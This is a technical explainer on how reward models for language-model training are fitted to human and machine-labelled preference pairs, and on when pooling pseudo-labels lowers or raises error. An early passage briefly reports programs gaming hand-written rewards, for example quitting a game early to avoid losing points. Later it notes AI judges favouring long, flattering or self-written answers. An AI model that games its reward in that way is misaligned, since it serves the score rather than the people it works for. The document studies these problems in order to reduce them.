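# Machine-labelled preference data and the bias-variance trade-off in reward models

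## Reward models, preference pairs and machine labels

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers use one in place of human judges when training a language model, because the language model produces far more text than anyone could read. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a summariser this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The summariser wrote a million summaries in a training run, whereas people compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries over the whole project.

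A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. Developers fit the reward model to n pairs that people have labelled. When n is small, a different batch of pairs would have produced a noticeably different reward model, a problem statisticians call variance. One remedy is to have a machine, called the teacher, label N further pairs, with N much larger than n. These machine labels, called pseudo-labels, reduce the variance, but the reward model also learns the teacher's habitual mistakes, which statisticians call bias.

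Learning from comparisons predates its use in chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a designer writes the reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where this went wrong, including programs that accumulated intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative judgements instead, such as which of two behaviours is better. This approach later became known as "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

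### From a human choice to a trained policy

Stiennon and colleagues give an example from their summarisation project of a pair that is hard to label. The Reddit post came from a woman who was dreading shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, who was coming along. In summary A, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she only expects to blubber and offend her mother-in-law. A is slightly inaccurate, since she never quite says she has doubts about the dresses, and B is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most pairs.

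To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between two hidden rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r^*$ is the true reward, which nobody observes, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means that people choose each response half the time, and a gap of 1 means that they choose the first about 73% of the time. Seven votes are too few for a reliable estimate, but their split would imply a gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29, between summaries A and B.

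The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training chooses $\phi$ to make the observed human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response that the labeller preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^{l}$ is the other one. With a fitted gap of 0.29 in favour of A, a vote for A contributes 0.56 to the sum and a vote for B contributes 0.85. The slope of each term with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 1$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly move it, while pairs that it ranks the wrong way round pull hardest. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore does more damage than a wrong label on a close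 one.

The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average learned reward of responses that the policy $\pi$ writes to prompts from the collection $D$. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy equals the fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. The exact solution reweights the reference policy, so that $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid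 x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text in its training pairs, and optimising a policy too far against its scores makes the responses worse, which is known as over-optimisation. A simpler way to use the same scores is best-of-k, which samples k responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without further training.

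Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward model's error is therefore best measured on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

### Why human labels are scarce

The most obvious reason to use machine labels is price. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, ten thousand dollars buys at most about ten thousand human comparisons, or more than a million machine ones.

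Good labels also require managing the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers to train on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. The dataset took thousands of labeller hours. Companies that buy labels from a vendor sign contracts that run for weeks, and Lambert expects them to discard much of the early batches.

A reward model works best when its training pairs resemble the current policy's responses. Each round of training changes the policy, so older pairs fit it a little less well. Developers therefore want on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the policy in training.

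### Bias and variance

Suppose a team repeated its data collection many times, each time drawing a fresh sample of n comparisons from different posts and labellers and fitting the same reward model from scratch. The difference between the model's scores for summaries A and B would vary between repetitions. Some of that variation would come from training itself. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting values of the extra layer affected the outcome, and they trained three to ten copies of each reward model to pick the best.

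Write $\Delta^*$ for the true gap, $\hat\Delta_S$ for the gap fitted on sample $S$, and $\bar\Delta$ for the average of $\hat\Delta_S$ over all the repetitions. The mean squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat\Delta_S - \Delta^*)^2\big] = (\bar\Delta - \Delta^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat\Delta_S - \bar\Delta)^2\big]$$

This follows from writing the error as $(\hat\Delta_S - \bar\Delta) + (\bar\Delta - \Delta^*)$, squaring it and averaging over repetitions. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The squared bias, $(\bar\Delta - \Delta^*)^2$, is the error that remains however often the team repeats the exercise. The variance is the average of $(\hat\Delta_S - \bar\Delta)^2$.

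In an invented example of the trade-off, summary A's true lead over summary B is 0.29, and the teacher overrates long summaries. A is about twice as long as B, so the teacher overstates A's lead.

| Training data | Fitted gap in five repetitions | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | −0.60, 0.00, 0.30, 0.70, 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| With a mildly biased teacher | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
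| With a more biased teacher | 0.81, 0.86, 0.91, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.38 |

The mildly biased teacher halves the error even though it is wrong in the same direction every time, while the more strongly biased one makes the error larger than it is with no teacher. Machine labels reduce the error only when they add less squared bias than the variance they remove. A larger squared error does not always mean a worse ranking, however. Even in the last row, all five models correctly put A first, while one of the five fitted to human pairs alone puts B first.

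Adding pseudo-labels does not reduce the bias. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled training, the simplest way to combine human and machine labels, which treats every label as equally trustworthy. With n human pairs and N machine pairs, the human pairs receive n/(n+N) of the total weight. If there are 1,000 human pairs and 19,000 machine pairs, the teacher supplies 95% of the training signal. As N grows, the variance shrinks and the fitted model converges on the preferences in the teacher's labels.

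Labelled-only training, which uses just the n human pairs, also has some bias, because a network of limited size cannot represent every preference and small samples can distort the fit. This bias is small enough to ignore in most discussions of pseudo-labels.

### Disagreement between people and errors of a teacher

Human labellers often disagree, but much of their disagreement behaves like random noise, which averaging reduces. In the summarisation data, two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. Three labels from one AI judge with a fixed bias towards long answers would mostly agree and contain the same error, so averaging would not remove it.

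The Bradley-Terry model already allows for people disagreeing on close pairs, but not for extra errors from carelessness. If each label is reversed at random with probability ρ, the flip rate, the chance that the label favours the better response falls from $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ to $\tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\big(\sigma(\Delta^*)-\tfrac12\big)$, where $\Delta^*$ is the true gap. With a true gap of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, that chance drops from 73% to 64%, and a model fitted to unlimited data would give a gap of 0.57. Random flips therefore bias gaps towards zero, but this is fairly harmless because the order of the two responses stays the same as long as ρ is below one half. A systematic error depends on the content of the responses and can reverse the order of a whole class of pairs.

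Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The rule is useful, but his own account of data collection somewhat undercuts it. The opening words of a response can sway preference data disproportionately, and some of the flattery in trained models reflects the people who labelled the data. In an earlier summarisation project that Stiennon and colleagues cite, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. The definition of bias given above excludes such habits because its target is the reward function that unlimited comparisons from the same labellers would reveal. If those labellers like flattery, the target reward function also favours it.

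### Where pseudo-labels come from

In self-training, the teacher is the reward model itself. Developers fit it to the n human pairs, use it to score the responses in new pairs, label the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and refit it on all the pairs. The method comes from classification, where a program trained on a few labelled examples assigns classes to unlabelled ones and is then trained on those labels too. Frankel and colleagues cite Lee (2013), Arazo and colleagues (2019) and Sohn and colleagues (2020).

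The new pairs add prompts and responses, but no evidence about what people want. If the label is the teacher's own probability $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$ instead of a firm choice, the slope of the loss at the current gap is exactly zero, so the new pair doesn't change the model. A firm choice does change the model, by widening a gap it already had. This can help when similar responses deserve similar scores, because confident labels then spread to neighbouring cases, and it is a reason to keep only pairs with a large gap. The pseudo-labels also have variance that increasing N does not average out, because the teacher is trained on the same n human pairs. A different sample of human pairs would have produced a different teacher and shifted all N pseudo-labels together.

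A separate reward model, often a smaller one, can do the labelling instead. Lambert mentions off-the-shelf reward models among the ways teams avoid collecting human data from scratch. An off-the-shelf model adds information because it was trained on comparisons that other people made for another project. Its bias comes from differences between the two projects in instructions, labellers and response style. A small reward model fitted to the same n pairs would add no outside information. Because it is simpler, it would probably vary less from sample to sample and miss more of the detail.

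Most current interest is in the AI judge, a separate language model that compares two responses. Its use in training goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Lambert describes it, the judge receives a prompt, two responses marked A and B, and some written principles, and selects the response that is better and closer to the principles. In early versions, the developers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A and B. An AI judge brings much information that n comparisons of summaries cannot contain, including factual knowledge from its training text, whatever its makers taught it about other people's preferences, and the written principles. Frankel and colleagues list a bias towards long answers and flattery among its known faults. Lambert adds that language models tend to rate their own responses above those of other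 models, which is a problem when the judge and the policy are the same model or closely related.

A hand-written rule can label some preference pairs without a model. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For precise instructions, Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Developers prompt a model once with that condition and once without it, and mark the first poem as better. The rule uses an exact fact about the task, such as an answer key, that few human labellers would check as reliably. It always returns the same label for the same pair, so all of its error comes from what it leaves out. For example, it ignores the poem's quality, so it always ranks a dull poem that meets the condition above a lovely one that breaks it once.

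## When pooling machine labels lowers a reward model's error

Any of these teachers can make a reward model better or worse. To see what decides which, suppose every pair in a dataset has the same true reward gap $\Delta^*$, so each label is evidence about one number. People label $n$ of the pairs and a teacher labels $N$ others.

If a share p of the human labels favours the first response, the Bradley-Terry model gives a fitted gap of log(p/(1−p)). Over repeated samples of n labels, its variance is about v/n, where v = 1/[p(1−p)]. The value of v is 4 for evenly matched responses, about 5 at a gap of 1 and about 22 at a gap of 3. It rises because near-unanimous votes barely distinguish a large gap from a larger one. The gap of 0.29 from the seven votes on summaries A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.76.

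The human estimate, $\hat\Delta_H$, is unbiased apart from a small-sample distortion that is safe to ignore here. The teacher's estimate, $\hat\Delta_M$, has mean $\Delta^* + b$, where $b$ is the teacher's bias, and variance $v_f/N$.

### The best weight and the pooled weight

Give the teacher's estimate weight w and the human estimate weight 1−w. The combined estimate has bias wb. If the two samples are independent their variances add, so the mean squared error is

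$$E(w) = w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\frac{v}{n} + w^2\frac{v_f}{N}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $wb^2 + w\,v_f/N = (1-w)\,v/n$, and therefore

$$w^* = \frac{v/n}{v/n + v_f/N + b^2}$$

Statisticians derived this weight for other problems. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) uses it for interrupted trials, where data from before the pandemic are unbiased and later data may be biased. The error at the best weight is always below v/n, so a developer who knows b can lower the error by giving even a badly biased teacher a little weight.

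Pooled training ignores b and sets w = N/(n+N). Whether that helps follows from the shape of E(w), which is a parabola. It starts at v/n when w is 0, falls to its lowest point at $w^*$, and climbs back to v/n at $2w^*$. Pooling therefore beats labelled-only training exactly when N/(n+N) is below $2w^*$, which rearranges to

$$b^2 < \frac{v}{n} + \frac{2v - v_f}{N}$$

When N is very large, pooling lowers the error only if |b| is smaller than $\sqrt{v/n}$, the standard error of the human estimate. Each extra human label lowers that limit.

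When v = v_f = 4 and N = 10,000, pooling helps if |b| is below about 0.20 with 100 human labels, or below about 0.07 with 1,000. On an evenly matched pair, a bias of 0.20 moves the preference from 50% to 55%, and a bias of 0.07 moves it to just under 52%. Few AI judges are likely to be that accurate on every kind of pair. The table shows one teacher, with a bias of 0.10, at three sizes of human dataset.

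| Human pairs | Labelled-only error | Pooled error | Teacher's weight when pooled | Best weight | Error at best weight | Largest bias at which pooling helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0102 | 99% | 79% | 0.0083 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0086 | 91% | 28% | 0.0029 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.00040 | 0.0027 | 50% | 4% | 0.00039 | 0.03 |

Pooling the same teacher's labels cuts the error by three quarters at n = 100 but more than doubles it at n = 1,000. The error rises in the second case because pooling gives the teacher's labels 91% of the weight. At a weight of 28%, they would still have lowered the error by more than a quarter.

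Collecting more machine labels makes this worse. At n = 1,000, raising N from 10,000 to a million raises the pooled error from 0.0086 to 0.0100, whereas stopping at 250 machine labels would have lowered it to 0.0036. A similar limit applies when a language model answers a question many times and trains on its own majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the chance that a small sample misses the model's most common answer from the chance that the most common answer is wrong, and more sampling reduces only the first.

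Adding more teachers reduces error only slightly if they share a bias. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) shows that sources with a common bias should be weighted in inverse proportion to their variances, but that their total weight can never exceed (v/n)/(v/n + b²). For the teacher in the table, at n = 1,000, that ceiling is 29%, and one teacher alone would get 28%.

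### From one gap to a whole reward model

Real pairs have different gaps, and one set of human labels has to determine all of them. For a linear reward model with d adjustable weights and small gaps, the variance of the fitted gap, averaged over the training pairs, is about dv/n. The largest tolerable bias, now measured as a root mean square over pairs, therefore rises to about $\sqrt{dv/n}$. With 1,000 human pairs and 100 weights that is 0.63, far above 0.07, so the break-even numbers above should not serve as thresholds for a real dataset. The relevant quantity is closer to the number of human pairs per adjustable weight, but nobody can reliably count the effective weights in a fine-tuned language model.

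In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of the variance term. They approximate the squared error of a predicted reward by $g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi)\,g$ plus a constant for randomness in the labels, where $g$ measures how strongly the reward responds to each parameter and $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi)$ measures how much the fitted parameters vary between samples. If a response resembles little in the training data, its predicted reward can depend on poorly determined parameters and have a large variance, so the same teacher bias may be tolerable for that response but harmful for others. Their formula has no bias term and would need one if the training set included pseudo-labels.

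Frankel and colleagues also derive the one-gap formula, but by analysing the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. If a step mixes human-labelled and teacher-labelled gradients with weights 1−w and w, the mixed gradient's mean squared error is E(w), with b replaced by the distance between the average gradients under the two kinds of label. That distance changes as the model trains, and so does the best weight.

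In practice nobody knows b. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) studies this case and compares every combination with the cautious alternative of using the unbiased estimate alone. The obvious way to measure b is to subtract the human estimate from the teacher's. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{v/n + v_f/N}$, which equals the break-even bias exactly when v = v_f. With 100 human labels, a team needs to know whether |b| is below 0.20 but can only measure b with a standard error of 0.20. A comparison this noisy would detect a badly biased teacher, but it cannot distinguish a mildly useful one from a mildly harmful one. Teams can measure b more precisely by having the teacher label the human-labelled pairs as well, which is the starting point for methods that correct its bias.

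### Labels flipped at random

Random errors, by contrast, shrink large gaps most. At a flip rate of ρ, they change the preference probability p to ρ + (1−2ρ)p. At ρ = 0.2, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, as in the earlier example, and a gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.22. No learned gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, however much better one response is.

A decomposition in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) explains the shrinkage. If each label flips at random with probability ρ, the expected loss equals (1−2ρ) times the clean loss plus ρ times the sum of the losses for the two possible labels. For the Bradley-Terry loss, that sum is smallest when the reward gap is zero and grows with the gap in either direction, so it acts as an unintended penalty on large gaps.

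The guarantee that random flips preserve the order applies to models flexible enough to fit each pair's probability separately. Long and Servedio (2008, summarised in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, 2016) showed that random flips can make a linear model trained with a standard convex loss little better than guessing. A developer who freezes a language model and trains only its output layer is fitting a linear model of this kind.

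Even a very flexible reward model has to give each response a single score, and large gaps between rewards shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0, and labellers compare the first with the fourth, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. At ρ = 0.2, the gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. The two gaps of 1.4 shrink to 0.76 each, so the second response scores 1.52 above the fourth. The labellers never compared the first and second responses, and the model wrongly ranks the second above the first.

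Pooling machine labels increases squared error at flip rates well below those that reverse the ranking. At a true gap of 1, uncorrected flips at ρ = 0.2 produce a bias of −0.43, twice the break-even value at n = 100. Pooling these labels would increase the squared error of the estimated gap without reversing its sign.

A developer who knows ρ can remove this bias. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss $\ell(t,y)$ for prediction t and label y with

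$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(t,y) - \rho\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2\rho}$$

where −y is the opposite label. At ρ = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Averaged over the flips, the contributions from wrong labels cancel and the clean loss remains.

Random flips increase variance because they reduce the information each label carries about the gap. That information is the squared slope of the label's probability divided by the label's variance. Flipping multiplies the slope by 1−2ρ. Near a gap of zero, the label's variance stays at one quarter, so a label subject to flips carries (1−2ρ)² of a clean label's information. At ρ = 0.2 that is 36%, which makes 10,000 machine labels worth 3,600 clean ones and raises $v_f$ from 4 to about 11. The loss is larger for obvious pairs, and at a gap of 3 a label subject to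 flips carries only about 9% of a clean label's information, because flips outnumber the few genuine labels that favour the worse response.

Natarajan and colleagues find a matching result for classification in general: the part of their error bound that depends on the model's flexibility grows in proportion to 1/(1−2ρ). On one synthetic dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. By the information formula, each label that noisy carries 4% as much information as a clean one near a zero gap, so the correction needs many of them. Plain pooling with labels this noisy would lose the benefit of the human labels. At ρ = 0.45, for example, corrected labels have no bias but $v_f$ is 400, and pooling 10,000 of them with 1,000 human labels raises the error from 0.004 to 0.033.

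Most such corrections require knowing the flip rate, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in using them. Natarajan and colleagues instead tune the rates on held-out data.

Their theory also covers flips that are more likely in one direction, as happens with preference pairs when a judge favours whichever response it reads first. Suppose the judge mislabels 30% of the second response's wins and 10% of the first's. A model that learned the judge's labels perfectly would rank the first response higher whenever its true chance of winning exceeded one third. Shuffling the order of the responses fixes this, because each response then benefits from the bias half the time and the judge's labels behave as if they flipped at random with ρ = 0.2.

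### Errors that depend on the responses

Shuffling does not correct a teacher's bias towards longer responses. Compare two teachers that each pick the better response in 80% of pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second always picks the longer response, which is the better one in 80% of pairs. With unlimited labels from the first teacher, a flexible model ranks the better response higher in every pair, but with unlimited labels from the second, it ranks the worse response higher in the 20% of pairs where that response is longer. Natarajan's correction with ρ = 0.2 would make the second model more confident in those mistakes, because it reverses the shrinkage caused by random errors, and the second teacher makes none. Overall agreement with human labels does not distinguish the two teachers, so a team would need to check agreement separately on pairs where the shorter response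 is better.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the error rate as ρ(x), a function of the example x. The expected loss on an example is then 1−ρ(x) times the loss for the right label plus ρ(x) times the loss for the wrong one. Wherever ρ(x) exceeds one half, the wrong label's loss gets more weight, whatever the error rate elsewhere. For the teacher that favours longer responses, ρ(x) is 0 on most pairs and 1 on the rest.

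They also estimated the noise in public preference datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. It flagged 48% of SHP and 39% of HH-RLHF, which people labelled, and 6% of UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. A model fitted to a consistently biased teacher learns to predict the biased labels, so Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them, and the lower rate for UltraFeedback is not evidence that machine labels are more accurate. People can also disagree on close pairs without anyone making an error, so some of the flagged human labels may not be mistakes. HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset, had a rate of only 4%, so the kind of labeller does not explain the whole difference.

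Some systematic errors distort the scale of the rewards but mostly preserve their order. If people choose the better response 73% of the time and a more consistent teacher chooses it 95% of the time, the model learns a reward gap of 3 instead of 1. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports something similar in a music reward model that was trained on pseudo-labels and then fine-tuned on real preferences. As training on pseudo-labels continued, the loss on held-out pseudo-labels stayed stable while the loss on real preferences rose substantially, yet accuracy changed much less. The model had become overconfident, which the paper attributes to differences between the pseudo-labelled and real data.

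The developers' remedy was label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number. Lowering the label to 0.95 changes the expected loss exactly as flipping 5% of labels at random would, so the shrinkage from random noise was useful here. Accuracy on musicality after fine-tuning rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. But the developers also cut the pseudo-label stage to 1.5 passes through the data, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain.

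### A reward model that labels its own data

In self-training, a pair that the reward model labels with its own probability (a soft label) does not change the model. Training on a whole dataset of human and soft labels together also leaves the model unchanged, as long as there is no regularisation (a penalty or other technique that restrains the fit).

Let $\phi_0$ be the parameters that minimise the loss on the human pairs, $L_H$. On a new pair, the model with parameters $\phi$ gives probability $p_\phi$ to the first response, and the soft label is $q = p_{\phi_0}$. The loss on that pair is

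$$-q\log p_\phi - (1-q)\log(1-p_\phi) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\phi)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the soft label, which does not depend on $\phi$. The KL divergence, here between two probabilities for a single choice, is never negative and equals zero when $p_\phi = q$. So $\phi_0$ minimises the loss on every new pair, and therefore the average loss $L_M$ over all of them. It also minimises $L_H$, by definition. For any weight α between 0 and 1,

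$$\alpha L_H(\phi) + (1-\alpha)L_M(\phi) \;\ge\; \alpha L_H(\phi_0) + (1-\alpha)L_M(\phi_0)$$

Adding a million new pairs does not change the model. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved the soft-label part of this result for classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* and noted that it also holds for finite datasets. The human-label part adds only the last inequality.

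Developers can escape the result in several ways, though some of them achieve less than one would expect.

- Hard labels widen the gaps, but they need not change a single choice. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can fit its own hard labels ever more closely by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which leaves every ranking as it was.
- Filtering out uncertain pairs has no effect on soft labels, because $\phi_0$ minimises the loss pair by pair and so on any subset. With hard labels the choice of pairs matters.
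- A teacher with a different architecture can produce probabilities that the student would not have reached from the human pairs. If the teacher is simpler and varies less between samples, copying it helps when its squared bias plus its variance is below the student's own variance.
- New regularisation shifts the minimum. A penalty that was already there when the model learned from the human pairs does so only if its strength relative to the human loss changes, which happens in pooled training when the human loss drops to a share n/(n+N) of the total.

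Kumar and colleagues tested two of these on images that changed gradually, such as digits rotated a little further at each stage. The classifier relabelled each stage itself. Final accuracy on the digits was 44% with soft labels and regularisation, 46% with hard labels and no regularisation, and 84% with hard labels and regularisation. Data for reward models rarely drifts in such an orderly way, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

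Soft labels can still work when combined with other changes to training. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) reports better image classification with soft labels than with hard ones, but its method adds a penalty that pushes each prediction towards a single class, because soft labels alone guide the network only weakly. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, keeps pseudo-labels that pass a confidence rule, recalibrates the model's scores on the human comparisons, and restarts the reward model from random values before each new round. Restarting alone does not change the minimum of the training loss, although a neural network may reach a different solution when retrained.

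Any real improvement must come from structure in the unlabelled pairs. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that a student can surpass its teacher if each small group of examples has enough close neighbours of the same class, and if regularisation makes the student give neighbours similar predictions. The correct labels nearby can then override the wrong ones. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied linear classifiers on data from two overlapping clouds of points. With 20 labelled examples in 400 dimensions, repeated self-training improved accuracy only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeded a threshold. They also found that rejecting uncertain examples helped, and that without a clear separation in the data an unregularised method could stop improving.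 Preference data may often lack that separation, because two responses from the same policy tend to be close in quality.

Without such structure, the student inherits the teacher's sampling error. The formula for E(w) assumed independent estimates. If the estimates have covariance c, the error gains a term 2w(1−w)c. Suppose the teacher draws each label at random from its own probabilities. Its N labels then average out to $\hat\Delta_H$ plus some labelling noise, which gives the teacher's estimate a variance of $v/n + v_f/N$ and makes c equal to v/n. With b = 0, the total comes to

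$$E(w) = \frac{v}{n} + w^2\,\frac{v_f}{N}$$

which no positive weight brings below the labelled-only error. If the 100 people in one sample happened to overrate summary A by 0.2, all 10,000 pseudo-labels lean towards A by 0.2 as well.

The sampling error of an off-the-shelf reward model is independent of the n human labels, so averaging the model's estimate with the human estimate can reduce the error. But that sampling error stays fixed as long as the team uses the same model, so within one project it counts towards b.

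## Estimators that correct or limit the teacher's bias

Comparing a teacher's labels with human labels on the same pairs can reveal the teacher's bias. Suppose people compared 100 pairs of a longer and a shorter response and chose the longer one 55 times. The teacher chooses the longer one 70 times on the same pairs, so it seems to overrate length by 15 percentage points. On 10,000 other pairs, it chooses the longer response 66% of the time. Subtracting the 15 points gives an estimate that people would choose the longer response in 51% of those pairs.

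The corrected estimate is lower than the 55% of the 100 pairs in which people chose the longer response. The teacher picked the longer response more often in those 100 pairs than in the other 10,000, which suggests that the 100 contained unusually good long responses. People probably chose the longer response slightly too often there as well, and the correction removes this sampling error along with the teacher's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

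### The prediction-powered loss

The same correction works for a training loss. Write $L_n$ for the average loss on the n human-labelled pairs, $L_n^f$ for the average loss on those same pairs with the teacher's labels in place of the human ones, and $L_N^f$ for the average loss on the N other pairs, which only the teacher has labelled. Frankel and colleagues write the prediction-powered loss as

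$$L(\phi;\lambda) = L_n(\phi) + \lambda\big(L_N^f(\phi) - L_n^f(\phi)\big)$$

If both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source, $L_n^f$ and $L_N^f$ have the same expected value, because the same teacher labels both. Any multiple of their difference therefore averages zero over repeated samples, so the expected loss equals the expected loss on human labels for any λ. This holds however bad the teacher is, although a bad teacher can still add variance.

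Setting λ to 0 gives labelled-only training, and setting it to 1 gives the original prediction-powered method. *Doubly-Robust Self-Training* (Zhu et al., 2023) uses λ = N/(N+n), which makes the loss equal to the average loss on the teacher's labels over all n+N pairs, plus a correction of $L_n - L_n^f$. If every teacher label matches the human one, the correction is zero and the model trains on n+N correct labels. With 1,000 human pairs and 19,000 machine pairs, λ is 0.95, so in practice this choice differs little from λ = 1.

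The variance that matters during training is the gradient's. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient from one human-labelled pair, summed over the parameters, $\sigma_f^2$ the same quantity for the teacher's label, and C the covariance between the two gradients on the same pair. The corrected gradient has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 - 2\lambda C + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

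which is smallest at $\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2}$. When N is very large, λ = 1 beats labelled-only training only if C exceeds half of $\sigma_f^2$. A team that applies the full correction with a weakly related teacher ends up with a noisier gradient than if it had ignored the teacher.

Shoham and colleagues (2025) avoid this in prediction-powered semi-supervised learning (PP-SSL) by adjusting λ during training. At each step, their algorithm changes λ to shorten the corrected gradient. The expected squared length of that gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. Since λ affects only the variance, changing it to shorten the gradient reduces noise on average.

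### Accepting some bias

If $\sigma^2 = \sigma_f^2 = 1$, C = 0.6, n = 50 and N is very large, labelled-only training has a gradient variance of 1/50 = 0.02, and the best λ, 0.6, lowers it to 0.0128. More machine labels cannot lower it further because the term in N is already negligible. An accurate teacher with a tiny bias could supply a far better gradient on its own, but every method above keeps the full human gradient and therefore most of its noise.

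ABC-Align, the method that Frankel and colleagues propose, lets the human gradient shrink as well. Write $g_H$ for the average gradient on the human-labelled pairs with human labels, $g_T$ for the gradient on those pairs with teacher labels, and $g_U$ for the gradient on the other pairs with teacher labels. The combined gradient is

$$\hat g = a\,g_H + b\,g_U + (1-a-b)\,g_T$$

Here a and b are weights, and B is the difference between the teacher's expected gradient and the human one. B is not zero even for a teacher that only flips labels at random.

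The expected value of $g_H$ is the true gradient, while $g_U$ and $g_T$ each have bias B. The weights on $g_U$ and $g_T$ add up to 1−a, so the bias of $\hat g$ is (1−a)B, whatever the value of b. With a fixed a, training therefore moves toward the same solution as it would with a loss that gives human labels weight a and teacher labels weight 1−a.

The two gradients on the human-labelled pairs share their sampling error, and $g_U$ is independent of both. Adding squared bias and variance gives the mean squared error, with $B^2$ short for the squared length of B:

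$$V(a,b) = (1-a)^2B^2 + \frac{a^2\sigma^2 + (1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2 + 2a(1-a-b)C}{n} + \frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

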